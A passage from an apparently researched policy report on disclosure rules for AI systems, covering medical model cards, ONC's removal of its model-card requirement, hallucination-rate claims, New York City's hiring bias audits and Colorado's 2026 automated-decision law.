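Article 13 is most demanding about a system's limits, because it covers foreseeable circumstances as well as known ones, including foreseeable misuse. A provider that had never tested its alert on patients without a fever could still foresee problems if the score depended heavily on temperature. But the Article does not require a particular measure of accuracy or confidence intervals, and because it requires results by group only "when appropriate", providers have room to leave them out.

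The FDA's draft is the most exact about statistics. It recommends that labelling give results by age, sex, disease severity, hospital site and equipment, and repeat them for each threshold where applicable. If a hospital can change the threshold, the labelling should explain how staff can see which one is active. FDA guidance does not bind companies even in final form, and the draft describes its model card as an example, not a template.

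The draft also explains how a device can look accurate by rejecting difficult cases. It gives the example of two phone apps that detect a skin disease with the same model, one of which rejects more photographs as low quality. If each app received 1,000 photographs, the stricter one might reject 200 and classify 760 of the other 800 correctly (95%), while the other might reject 50 and classify 865 of the remaining 950 correctly (91%). If every rejected photograph counts as a failure, as in the worst-case check that the FDA suggests, the stricter app scores 76% and the other 86.5%. A model card that gives only the 95% would therefore make the stricter app look better, even though it gives fewer patients a correct result.

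ONC's list is the most demanding about testing, but developers may mark 11 of its 31 attributes as unavailable. These include everything about external validation (testing on data from a different source than the training data), results from outside and local data, studies of whether patients did better, and the update schedule. A developer could therefore comply without anyone having tested its product outside the company's own data.

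Outside tests can produce very different results from those a developer reports. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues tested a sepsis alert from Epic, a large American supplier of health-record software, on about 38,000 hospital stays in Michigan. At the threshold they examined, the alert missed two thirds of the sepsis cases, and its overall performance was well below what Epic had reported.

Software covered by ONC's regulation must still show when information is missing. A purchasing committee that reads "external validation: not available" knows it would be relying on the company's own tests. The developer also cannot mark fairness in its own test data as unavailable, though it can choose the fairness measure. The other two documents are mostly meant to list known biases and limits, or group results where appropriate, so a provider that never compared age groups might have nothing to report.

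None of the three versions requires a company to give the direction and size of each limitation and tell users what to do about it, so a company could probably fill in the line on limitations with the useless sentence about populations that differ from the training data.

### How much companies publish

Public documents on AI-enabled medical devices in the United States often lack the basic results that a model card would need. Hayes (2025), in *Study*, reports that George Siontis and colleagues analysed 903 such devices listed by the FDA by August 2024. They searched the public record of each authorisation for clinical performance studies, which test a device on patients or their data, and found them for 505 devices (55.9%). For almost a quarter of the devices, the company stated that it had done no such study, and for almost a fifth, the documents did not make clear whether it had.

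Of the 505 studies, 145 gave information on subgroups by sex and 117 on subgroups by age, equivalent to 16% and 13% of all 903 devices. A hospital checking whether a device worked equally well for older patients would therefore have found relevant information for about one device in eight. Basic figures such as sensitivity were also typically missing.

These figures describe what companies published, and the FDA may have seen more. Three quarters of the devices were for radiology, where a test on stored scans can be informative even if the company does not call it a clinical study. The sample ends before the FDA issued its draft card, so it cannot show whether the draft improved anything. Companies recalled 43 of the devices, on average 1.2 years after authorisation, but better documents might not have prevented the faults. Harm reports about the same devices are separate evidence.

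The number of devices has since grown quickly. By the end of 2025, the FDA had authorised more than 1,450, and randomised trials supported fewer than 2% of them, according to *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), an opinion article in The Regulatory Review by Michael Craige, founder of the company Precoh.

Voluntary cards have similar gaps. Weixin Liang and colleagues (2024) analysed about 32,000 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Developers filled in the training section most consistently, while the evaluation and limitations sections were among the least complete. Most of these models are unrelated to the work of hospitals or police forces, so the study is limited evidence about high-stakes products. It suggests that a standard heading is not enough to make developers write about faults, even when the format is free and familiar.

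### The United States removes its rule

ONC's rule was the main American attempt to make disclosure compulsory. ONC said in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2024) that the requirements would promote trust and encourage wider use of fair and safe predictive tools. Developers had until 31 December 2024 to update their products. Certification is voluntary, but the California Department of Justice (2026) reports that nearly all general hospitals outside the federal system use certified software. The rule therefore reached most of the market.

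Developers had to supply full descriptions only for tools included in their own certified product. For tools that a hospital obtained elsewhere, the software had to provide fields where users could record the attributes, but nobody had to fill them in.

In December 2025 ONC proposed removing the model card requirement. ONC's summary of the proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, lists 34 of the certification programme's 60 criteria for removal and seven for revision. The final rule of 26 October 2026 removes only 14 criteria and revises seven, according to Healthcare Dive's *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (2026). But it still removes the model card requirement, including the source attributes, and developers' duty to analyse and reduce risks in their predictive tools, including risks to safety and fairness. The rule takes effect on 28 December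 2026, according to *Department of Health and Human Services* (2026), a procedural review by GAO, the congressional watchdog.

Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarises the government's reasons: clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, compliance costs discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in healthcare. In the proposal, ONC had also objected that technology companies outside the certification programme could sell similar tools without a card.

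The last complaint is partly justified. Two hospitals could use equally risky sepsis alerts, but only the one that got its alert from its health record supplier would have a right to the 31 attributes. Removing the requirement would treat the companies equally, but it would leave both hospitals without the information.

The cost argument is hard to assess. The government expects the rule to save $1.55 billion, but Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, makes clear that the rule also removes many requirements unrelated to AI, so this total does not show what the cards cost. A careful developer would probably do much of the work of producing a card anyway, such as testing the product and recording what data went into it. Keeping 31 descriptions current for every tool is an additional expense.

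The argument about other regulators is weaker. The FDA does not require a card. Decision-support tools that are not legally medical devices, models that hospitals build themselves and AI assistants often fall outside its authority, according to The Regulatory Review. For many of these tools, the anti-discrimination rule is the only federal safeguard left. It requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, sex, age or similar characteristics as inputs. One of the 31 attributes was a description of those inputs. After 28 December, hospitals will still have this duty but will have to ask for the information.

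### Who was supposed to read the cards

A large majority of public comments opposed the removal, according to Nonalgorithmic, and some argued that the cards were mainly for the teams that govern AI in a hospital, buy it and check its safety, rather than for bedside clinicians. A purchasing officer could use them to compare two products, and a safety team could check a supplier's promises against the results a year later.

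The regulation supports this reply, because it required developers to give access to "a limited set of identified users", which suggests that the cards were not meant to inform every clinician. ONC's observation about clinicians may therefore be correct, but it doesn't settle whether the cards were useful.

Neither side has published usage figures that would settle whether people read the cards. In the proposal, ONC said there was no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had ever opened a source attribute. But the regulation did not require developers to count openings, so public evidence would likely be missing even if people were reading the cards.

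The evidence from California is more about whether hospitals want information about AI tools than whether they use it. The state's attorney general began asking hospitals in 2022 how they dealt with racial bias in commercial decision tools. Many replied that they relied on the supplier's assurance that its product was unbiased, and they generally could not see how the product worked. Some had removed race from the data without checking whether that reduced the bias. The attorney general also cites a 2025 survey by the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and hospital group, in which about 90% of more than 150 respondents rated transparency as important. The respondents were members of the coalition, and agreeing that transparency is important commits them to nothing. Better evidence of demand is that 36 health systems have adopted the coalition's model card, although that does not show that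 a card changed anyone's decision.

Counting how often model cards are opened would be a poor test of the commenters' claim, because one opening could matter more than thousands of others. A committee might open a card once, see that nobody has tested the product on older patients, and reject it, while nurses might glance at cards thousands of times and change nothing. A useful survey would ask hospitals how often a card had led them to reject a product, change a threshold or demand another test. Model cards have been required for almost two years, which is long enough to run such a survey before abolishing the requirement.

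Hospitals can still demand the same information by contract. Runquist (2026), in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias*, offers them sample clauses and a checklist to complete before buying, with a separate approach for small hospitals and those that serve many poor patients. These hospitals may need it, because a rural hospital that depends on one record supplier can't easily threaten to buy elsewhere, as a large chain can. A hospital with bargaining power should probably ask for fewer than 31 items and insist on entries as specific as the example above, with new results after every update.

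### Error rates for written text

Model cards need different measures for tools that generate text. A sepsis alert either fires or does not, so its errors are easy to classify, but a summary of a patient's record can have one wrong sentence and 19 correct ones. The usual measure is the hallucination rate, which is how often a tool produces statements that its source material does not support.

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarised patients' conditions for hospital staff, advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. The Texas attorney general alleged that the company's accuracy figures were probably wrong and might have deceived hospitals. In a September 2024 settlement, Pieces denied breaking the law and paid no penalty, but it agreed either to define any such figures it advertised and explain how it had calculated them, or to hire an independent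 auditor to substantiate them. It also agreed to tell customers about known harmful uses of its products. Texas relied on its general law against deceptive trade practices rather than an AI-specific statute.

To interpret a rate of 1 per 100,000, a hospital first needs to know what the denominator counts. Suppose the hospital produces 100,000 summaries a year, each with 20 statements and 300 words.

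| Severe errors per 100,000... | Severe errors a year |
|---|---|
| summaries | 1 |
| statements | 20 |
| words | 300 |

The advertised number is the same in each row, but the hospital would have one severe error a year in the first row and nearly one a day in the last.

A model card that reports a severe error rate also needs to include the severity scale. If graders count an error as severe only when it could have killed the patient, the rate leaves out a wrong drug dose that prolongs a hospital stay. If one error in 1,000 meets their definition, a rate of 1 severe error per 100,000 summaries means about 1 error of any kind per 100 summaries. A hallucination rate can also miss dangerous omissions, because a summary that leaves out a penicillin allergy may contain no unsupported statements.

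The test method matters most when the advertised error rate is very low. By the rule of three (3/*n*), a company would need about 300,000 independent summaries without a severe error to show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1 per 100,000. If a doctor took five minutes to compare each summary with the patient's record, the review would take 25,000 hours, or about 14 years of full-time work. A company might have software check the summaries instead, but if the software finds only half of the severe errors, the true rate is twice the measured one. Buyers should also ask whether the company counted errors before or after its own staff corrected them.

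Without these details, even very different figures may not contradict each other. The Regulatory Review cites studies that found hallucination rates of 8% to 20% for language models used in clinical decision support, at least 8,000 times the rate Pieces advertised. The studies may have tested different tools on harder tasks, counted minor errors, or measured the share of whole answers that contained a hallucination.

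A usable claim might read: "Two doctors compared 2,000 randomly chosen discharge summaries from four hospitals with the full records. They found 14 summaries (0.7%) with a false statement that could have changed treatment, and 31 (1.6%) with an equally serious omission." A hospital could check that claim by repeating the test on its own records. But in a brochure, 0.7% looks 700 times worse than a rate of less than 1 per 100,000. A company that measures carefully may therefore lose sales to one that does not, unless buyers ask both for the same test.

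## Published bias audits and whether they change behaviour

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) allows employers to screen applicants with software only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results. Enforcement began in July 2023. No other jurisdiction had required such audits of commercial software before, so the law offers the most evidence on the effects of compulsory publication.

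### How the audit works

The law covers software that scores, ranks, classifies or recommends candidates for a job or promotion and "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. The city's rule for applying it, the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), limits this to employers that rely on the tool's output alone, give it more weight than any other criterion, or let it overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the tool's score and a recruiter's opinion equal weight is not covered. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out that employers decide for themselves whether they are covered.

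The employer is responsible for the audit, even if the tool's provider arranges it. The auditor must have had no part in making, selling or using the tool, and must not work for the employer or the provider or have a financial interest in either. The city keeps no list of approved auditors. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) says the rules also leave auditors to decide how to access the system, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

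Auditors normally use historical data, which are records of how the tool treated real candidates. Employers that use the same tool can pool their records, and each can rely on the pooled audit if it contributed some data or has never used the tool. The department's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), allows pooling even if the employers were hiring for different types of job. If there is too little historical data for a statistically significant audit, the auditor can use "test data" from elsewhere, including made-up data. The department has not defined "significant" or set standards for test data, though the summary must explain where the data came from. Auditors may not infer anyone's race or sex.

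The auditor then calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants whom the tool advances. The impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. If a tool advances 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, the selection rates are 30% and 20%, and the women's impact ratio is 0.20 / 0.30, or 0.67. The auditor repeats the calculation for each racial and ethnic category and for each combination of race and sex, but may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data.

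American regulators have long used the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The women's ratio of 0.67 is below that threshold, although with only 100 applicants in each group, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. The four-fifths rule is not the legal standard for discrimination, and Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer can post a ratio of 0.67 and keep using the tool, as long as it does not break separate anti-discrimination laws.

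Many tools produce scores instead of decisions. For these, the auditor compares scoring rates, meaning the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample.

The posted summary must include the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, their rates and ratios, the number of people whose race or sex is unknown, and the date the employer began using the tool. The employer must give applicants who live in the city ten business days' notice that it will use a tool, and must tell them which characteristics the tool assesses. Applicants can request a different selection process, but the employer does not have to offer one.

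Each day of use without an audit is a separate violation. The fine is up to $500 for the first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, so a year of unaudited use could cost an employer about $180,000 to $550,000 if the city detected it.

### What an impact ratio leaves out

An impact ratio compares how often a tool selects people from different groups, regardless of whether it chooses well. Suppose a tool advances 30 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, but picks the most capable men and chooses the women at random. The impact ratio is 1.00, even though the tool rejects most of the best women. Calculating error rates by group would reveal this, but that requires knowing how well the rejected applicants would have done the job, which employers almost never find out.

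The ratio also depends on the share of people the tool advances. A tool that advances 90% of men and 80% of women has a ratio of 0.89, above the four-fifths mark, although the gap is the same ten percentage points that produced a ratio of 0.67 in the earlier example.

For scoring tools, the median is often the wrong cutoff for measuring bias, because employers set their own thresholds. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, call the use of the median unrealistic. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the posted ratio is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers and 16 of them are men, the selection rates are 16% for men and 4% for women, and the ratio that matters to applicants is 0.25.

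The required calculations cover only sex, race and ethnicity. A tool that rejected nearly everyone over 50, or nearly everyone with a disability, could still have perfect ratios. Almost none of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues read went beyond the required categories.

Pooling can make a difference disappear. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rarely for finance jobs. With invented numbers, it might look like this:

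| | Black applicants selected | White applicants selected | Lowest impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67 (white applicants) |
| Finance job | 20 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.50 (Black applicants) |
| Both together | 80 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 1.00 |

The same thing happens on a large scale with real software. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained records of 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. The records came from pymetrics, whose software recommends applicants according to how they play online games. Overall, the software recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. No racial group's ratio fell below 0.8, so the pooled results look unremarkable.

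The researchers then calculated the ratios separately for each position with enough data. They counted a position as having an adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of positions tested. By this standard, about 11% of positions had an adverse impact on Black applicants, and these positions received 26% of all applications from Black people. About 5% had an adverse impact on Asian applicants, and these received 15% of all applications from Asian people. If the software had recommended both groups at the same rate as the most favoured group for each position, about 41,000 more of their applications would have gone forward.

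About 60% of applicants in the study had not stated their race, and the researchers could not tell who would have been good at the jobs. The data also end before the city began enforcing its law, and game-based tests may behave differently from software that reads CVs. Despite these gaps, the study found an adverse impact in dozens of positions, even though pymetrics says it tries to remove bias from every model it builds. A pooled audit of the kind the city accepts would not have revealed those positions.

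Pooling data across jobs helps small employers, which may have too few applicants to tell bias from chance. But publishing separate counts for each job would let readers pool the data themselves and also see the results for each job, which they cannot recover from a pooled table.

### What employers posted

Employers and providers published only 19 audits linked to the law in the first six months of enforcement. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants.

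Posting nothing on a website does not prove that the other 95% of employers broke the law. An employer may post nothing because it does not use such a tool, because it has decided that its tool is not covered, or because it is ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which nobody outside the company can tell whether it is complying with the law.

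Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for audits. By November 2024 they had found 116, in 44 reports posted by 31 organisations, and these covered only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. Just over half (53%) contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This figure and Wright and colleagues' finding that 96% of the ratios in their smaller collection were above 0.8 can both be right, because a full audit contains 23 ratios. If each had an independent 4% chance of falling below 0.8, about 61% of audits would contain at least one that did.

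A single low ratio is weak evidence against a tool, especially if the group is small. In one of the example tables in the city's rule, Native American women have a ratio of 0.79 because the tool selected 7 out of 17. If it had selected one more, the ratio would have been 0.90.

Missing data are a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several this was true of far more than half of them. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a tool selected *s* of the *n* applicants known to belong to a group, and the group of another *x* applicants is unknown, then:

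*s* / (*n* + *x*) ≤ the group's true selection rate ≤ (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*)

Both limits assume that all the unknown applicants belonged to the group. The lower limit assumes that the tool rejected them all, and the upper limit that it selected them all. Suppose a tool selected 40 of 100 Black applicants and half of the white applicants, a ratio of 0.80, and another 100 applicants did not state their race. The true selection rate for Black applicants could be from 20% to 70%, and if the white rate stays the same, the ratio could be from 0.40 to 1.40. By this method, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that the assumption is extreme. If the unknown applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the share that could have been below 0.8 falls to 28%.

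Some audits had no visible connection to actual hiring. About a sixth of the reports used test data. In one of these, the auditor produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator instead of the tool, so any tool would have looked fair. In another, every group had the same selection rate.

Published audits can easily mislead readers. One provider wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version apparently did not give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool.

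### Enforcement and the changes of 2026

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025 and called it "ineffective". The Comptroller's report, published in December 2025, found that the department had received two complaints about hiring tools in those two years. The low number is not very reassuring, because three quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer in question. Applicants also need to know that an employer used a tool before they can complain about it.

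The department reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff later reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, though one company could account for several. The violations concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data, and how companies posted the results. The department had taken the names from lists of companies that had posted audits, so its review could not have found companies that failed to post a required audit.

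The department told the Comptroller it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to track complaints properly and monitor whether companies renew their audits each year. But it declined to look for violations nobody had complained about, to investigate why it received so few complaints, or to follow up fully on the potential violations the Comptroller had found. It said it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm DCI sells bias audits, expect more consistent enforcement if the city keeps its promises.

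The audit requirements do not appear to have changed in 2026. In August, the department's web page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* still described the 2023 rule. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect employees. Illinois, by contrast, has since January 2026 banned discriminatory uses of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026).

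### Whether publication improves the tools

The New York law is meant to work through job-seekers. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes an applicant who learns that an employer uses AI, reads the audit and applies elsewhere if the tool looks biased, which would give employers a reason to buy better software. But experienced researchers struggled to find the audits, and somebody who needs a job can't be very choosy. Applying elsewhere may not help much either. Bommasani and colleagues found 42 pymetrics models in use at more than one company, so a rejected applicant could be assessed by the same model again at another employer.

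Nobody has shown that Local Law 144 made any tool fairer. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 versions of only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some of the new reports seemed to use data from the same period as the old ones. Without a version number for the software, readers also could not tell whether a better ratio came from a better tool or from different applicants.

The best evidence that publication can change products comes from older audits of face analysis software. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from IBM, Microsoft and Face++ that classified faces as male or female. In photographs of 1,270 members of parliament, the products misclassified 21% to 35% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. All three companies released new versions. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini then repeated the test and reported in *Actionable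 Auditing* (2019) that error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. They also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which *Gender Shades* had not covered, and found error rates for darker-skinned women of 31% and 23%.

Amazon and Kairos serve as a comparison group, because their software should also have improved if face analysis had been getting better across the industry. The comparison is imperfect, since nobody had run the earlier test on their products and the other three companies may already have been working on the problem. But Amazon also released an update after Raji and Buolamwini named it. *Saving Face* (2020) reported a later test on photographs of celebrities, in which the gap between lighter-skinned men and darker-skinned women was 0.5 percentage points for Amazon and 0.25 for Microsoft. For Clarifai, which the earlier audits had not covered,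 it was 19.1 points.

These results made *Gender Shades* a favourite example of successful auditing, and *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) credits it with having "led to fairer AI systems". The celebrity test supports a narrower conclusion, that companies probably fixed what they expected somebody to check again. Amazon and Microsoft had their smallest gaps on gender classification, the task on which outsiders had publicly tested them.

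The face-analysis tests also took place under quite different conditions from the audits in New York. Outsiders chose the photographs and the measure, gave every company the same test, named the companies and later checked what had changed. Under Local Law 144, employers decide whether the law covers them, the employer or provider can choose the auditor, and no public body compares the results. Because the face-analysis tests counted errors, a company could not easily defend a wrong answer as a legitimate business decision.

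### Reasons not to test

Compulsory publication may discourage companies from finding out about bias. An employer that posts an impact ratio of 0.67 gives rejected applicants' lawyers a starting point for a discrimination claim. An employer that decides the law does not cover its tool has no figure to post and, given the city's enforcement record, little reason to fear a fine. The rules also weaken the incentive to collect demographic data. An employer that does not ask applicants about race and sex cannot produce enough historical data for an audit, so it can use test data instead. Employers that used pymetrics decided whether the company could collect demographic data.

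Employers that do test may choose a favourable measure. Researchers call this "discrimination-hacking", by analogy with scientists who try different analyses until a result looks significant. An employer whose ratio fluctuates around 0.8 could calculate it for several periods and submit the best result. The city's guidance allows employers to limit the period, although it says the audit should explain why.

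The evidence for either kind of avoidance is circumstantial. Auditors have told interviewers that the law leaves room for cherry-picking, and the randomly generated scores show how little the city requires of test data. But no study has found an employer comparing several results and posting the best. More than half of the published audits contain a ratio below 0.8, so at least some employers post unflattering figures. The shortage of audits could mean that employers are avoiding tests, but it could also result from ignorance of the law or from its narrow definition of a covered tool. To find out, the department could ask a random sample of employers which tools they use and how much weight they give them.

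Voluntary disclosure also has an incentive problem. Pymetrics gave Bommasani and colleagues its records and had no power to veto their findings, and they published a paper about racial disparities in the company's recommendations. The researchers worry that other companies will now be less willing to share data, and they suggest that legislators consider requiring such access.

On balance, the evidence supports publishing tests that outsiders design, run on named products and repeat, but it does not yet support relying on tables that employers commission. Publication requirements seem most likely to deter testing when a company can avoid them by not testing. To prevent this, Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers be required to register an audit with the regulator before using a covered tool, and that the regulator keep all the audits in one public place. The regulator would also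 have to prescribe the audit data, because otherwise an employer could meet the requirement by registering a pooled table or a set of random scores.

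## What affected people and the public are told

A hypothetical bank uses an AI system to estimate loan applicants' income from their bank statements. The bank refuses anyone whose estimated income is below $2,500 a month. The system counts only deposits that arrive at regular intervals. A self-employed carpenter earns $3,100 a month, but her customers pay her at irregular times, so the system estimates her income at $1,900 and the bank turns her down. Over a year, 2,500 people who could afford the loan apply for it.

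| | Could afford the loan | Refused anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Regular pay | 2,000 | 100 (5%) |
| Irregular pay | 500 | 200 (40%) |
| Total | 2,500 | 300 (12%) |

The bank could tell the carpenter that it uses an AI system, explain its decision about her, or publish a record of the system's performance. A notice that the bank uses AI lets her ask for a human decision or go to another bank, but it gives her little reason to do either because it contains nothing about the system's errors.

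An explanation is more useful to her. If the bank writes that it estimated her income at $1,900 and requires $2,500, she can see that the figure is wrong and send in her invoices. But she will probably think the bank made this mistake only with her, and each of the 199 other people with irregular pay whom it wrongly refused will probably think the same about their own case.

Journalists and regulators can use a public record to compare banks, but the carpenter cannot learn from it whether she is one of the 300. If the record gives only the 12% total, readers cannot see the fault either. To publish the 40%, the bank would first have to think to split its results by how people are paid, and it would be more likely to split them by age or sex. If it kept count of the refusals it reversed after a challenge, and most of those involved people with irregular pay, it would know to test for differences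 by type of pay.

### Colorado's law of 2026

For decisions made from 1 January 2027, Colorado will require the notice and the explanation, but not the performance record. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May 2026, covers decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, healthcare and essential public services if the system's output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. Organisations of any size must comply, including non-profits (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026). California's rules, which start on the same day, apply only to larger or data-heavy businesses, and only if the system substantially replaces human judgement.

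Colorado's law has large exemptions and does not cover policing. Hospitals need only give patients a general notice that they use advanced technologies, except when a system helps decide who gets a job or financial assistance. The law exempts medical devices regulated by the FDA, so it would probably not cover the sepsis alert. Insurers subject to Colorado's separate law on insurance algorithms count as compliant in their insurance business. The law also excludes fraud prevention, where a false positive can put an innocent person under investigation.

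The bank must give notice before it uses the system, but a prominent link near the online application form is enough. If the outcome is adverse, the bank has 30 days to send a plain-language description of the decision and the system's role in it, and to explain the applicant's rights. Adverse outcomes include refusals and terms that are much worse than similar people get and effectively limit access. On request, the bank must name the system, its version, its developer (Colorado's word for the provider) and the types and sources of personal data used, as far as the developer has supplied this information. It can withhold trade secrets if it tells the applicant it is doing so.

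The carpenter could then ask the bank to correct inaccurate personal data, but this right does not extend to "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". The deposits on her statement are all correct, and the error is in the income estimate, which the bank could call a prediction. Her better remedy is a human review. The reviewer must have the training and authority to overturn the decision and must look at the underlying evidence. The bank owes her this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which the law does not define.

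Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. If every missing explanation counted separately, a bank that left 300 refusals unexplained could face penalties of up to $6 million. But until 2030 the attorney general must first allow 60 days to fix any violation that can be fixed, unless it was knowing or repeated. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the first year, enough for two fifths of a full-time post. From January 2028 the attorney general must report the number of enforcement actions each year, but this requirement expires with the 60-day period on 1 January 2030, so there will probably be only two reports.

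### The duties Colorado dropped

The new law replaced one that Polis signed in 2024, which never took effect. HR Dive and the law firm Morrison Foerster describe most of the earlier law's duties.

| | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Duty to take reasonable care | No new duty, though anti-discrimination law still applies |
| Impact assessments | Every year, and within 90 days of a modification | None |
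| Discrimination the deployer discovers | Report to the attorney general within 90 days | No duty to report |
| Public statement | Which systems the deployer uses and what information they collect | Notice that the deployer uses a system |
| After an adverse decision | Statement of the principal reasons and the system's contribution, correction and appeal | Description of the decision and the system's role, correction and, where commercially reasonable, human review |

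Technology firms and investors had objected that the 2024 law would hold back innovation, according to Axios' *Colorado lawmakers send new AI bill to the governor* (2026). Elon Musk's xAI also sued to block it. The attorney general agreed not to enforce the law while the court considered xAI's request for an injunction, and the court's order also covered any replacement passed in the same session, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*.

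Supporters of the rewrite argue that it keeps the protections that matter to individuals. In Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado's Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*, a sponsor says that someone who loses a job or a home because of a machine deserves to know the criteria and correct mistakes. Robert Rodriguez, the new law's main sponsor, told The Colorado Sun (2026) that consumers still had protections, but fewer than he would have liked.

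A story from another sponsor shows why the annual impact assessments dropped in the rewrite would have been useful. James Rashad Coleman, the president of the state senate, said at the signing that he once applied for a job and heard nothing. Two weeks later he applied for the same job "as James, not Rashad" and got it, CBS News reported in *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026). Coleman found the apparent discrimination by comparing the two applications. A letter explaining the first rejection might have cited his experience or qualifications, and he could not have shown that it was wrong. The assessments would have required the deployer, which has everyone's applications, to look for such differences.

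The 2024 law would not have revealed every kind of error either. Its assessments concerned discrimination against legally protected groups, which do not include people with irregular pay. The bank might have caught the fault only if it mainly affected, say, one ethnic group. The assessments would also have stayed in the deployers' files unless the attorney general asked for them. And a duty to report discrimination can discourage a company from looking for it, though the annual assessment would have made it harder to avoid looking.

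### How specific an explanation must be

The 2026 law requires the bank to describe the decision and the system's role but, unlike the 2024 law, does not expressly require it to give its reasons. The attorney general's August draft of the *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (Colorado Department of Law, 2026) would require a deployer to name the principal reasons, such as a credit score and length of employment, and not merely cite its "internal standards". A deployer that relied on a risk score would have to disclose the number, for example 82 out of 100, and the data behind it. If it relied on an inference, it would have to identify the inference and its basis. The carpenter would therefore learn that the bank had estimated her income and what it based the estimate on.

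A deployer that could not accurately explain why its system contributed to a refusal would break the rule. This could exclude some opaque models from these decisions. Lenders that send the refusal notices federal credit law requires could add the Colorado information to those notices instead of sending a second letter.

Under the draft, a deployer may choose to publish how often its system produces each result, but those figures would not show how many results were wrong. The department asked whether developers should have to disclose their tests and the results, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, but the August draft did not require this. Separate rules under the Colorado Privacy Act already require some companies to tell consumers whether they have evaluated a profiling system for accuracy, fairness or bias. The new law does not explain how its duties relate to those rules.

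Business groups think the rules go too far. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) sets out the US Chamber of Commerce's objections to a revised draft of 6 October. The draft would have the attorney general presume that a system influenced a decision if the decision-maker saw its output and the outcome was consistent with it. Crenshaw argues that a reviewer can reach the same conclusion independently.

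The objection has some merit. If a bank officer and a system each independently refused 30% of applicants, they would still agree in 58% of cases (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7). But the bank could rebut the presumption with evidence from the time of the decision, such as a record that the officer had examined the application independently. The bank, not the applicant, holds that evidence. In New York City, where employers decide for themselves whether the hiring law covers them, very few have posted audits or notices.

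Crenshaw also argues that companies cannot trace every source of their data, and should disclose categories such as "public records" instead of naming each data broker. Tracing data through several intermediaries could be expensive. But an applicant who learns only that the bank used "public records" does not know whom to ask for a correction. Crenshaw's fallback proposal, to name only the source that supplied the deployer directly, would at least tell the applicant whom to contact first.

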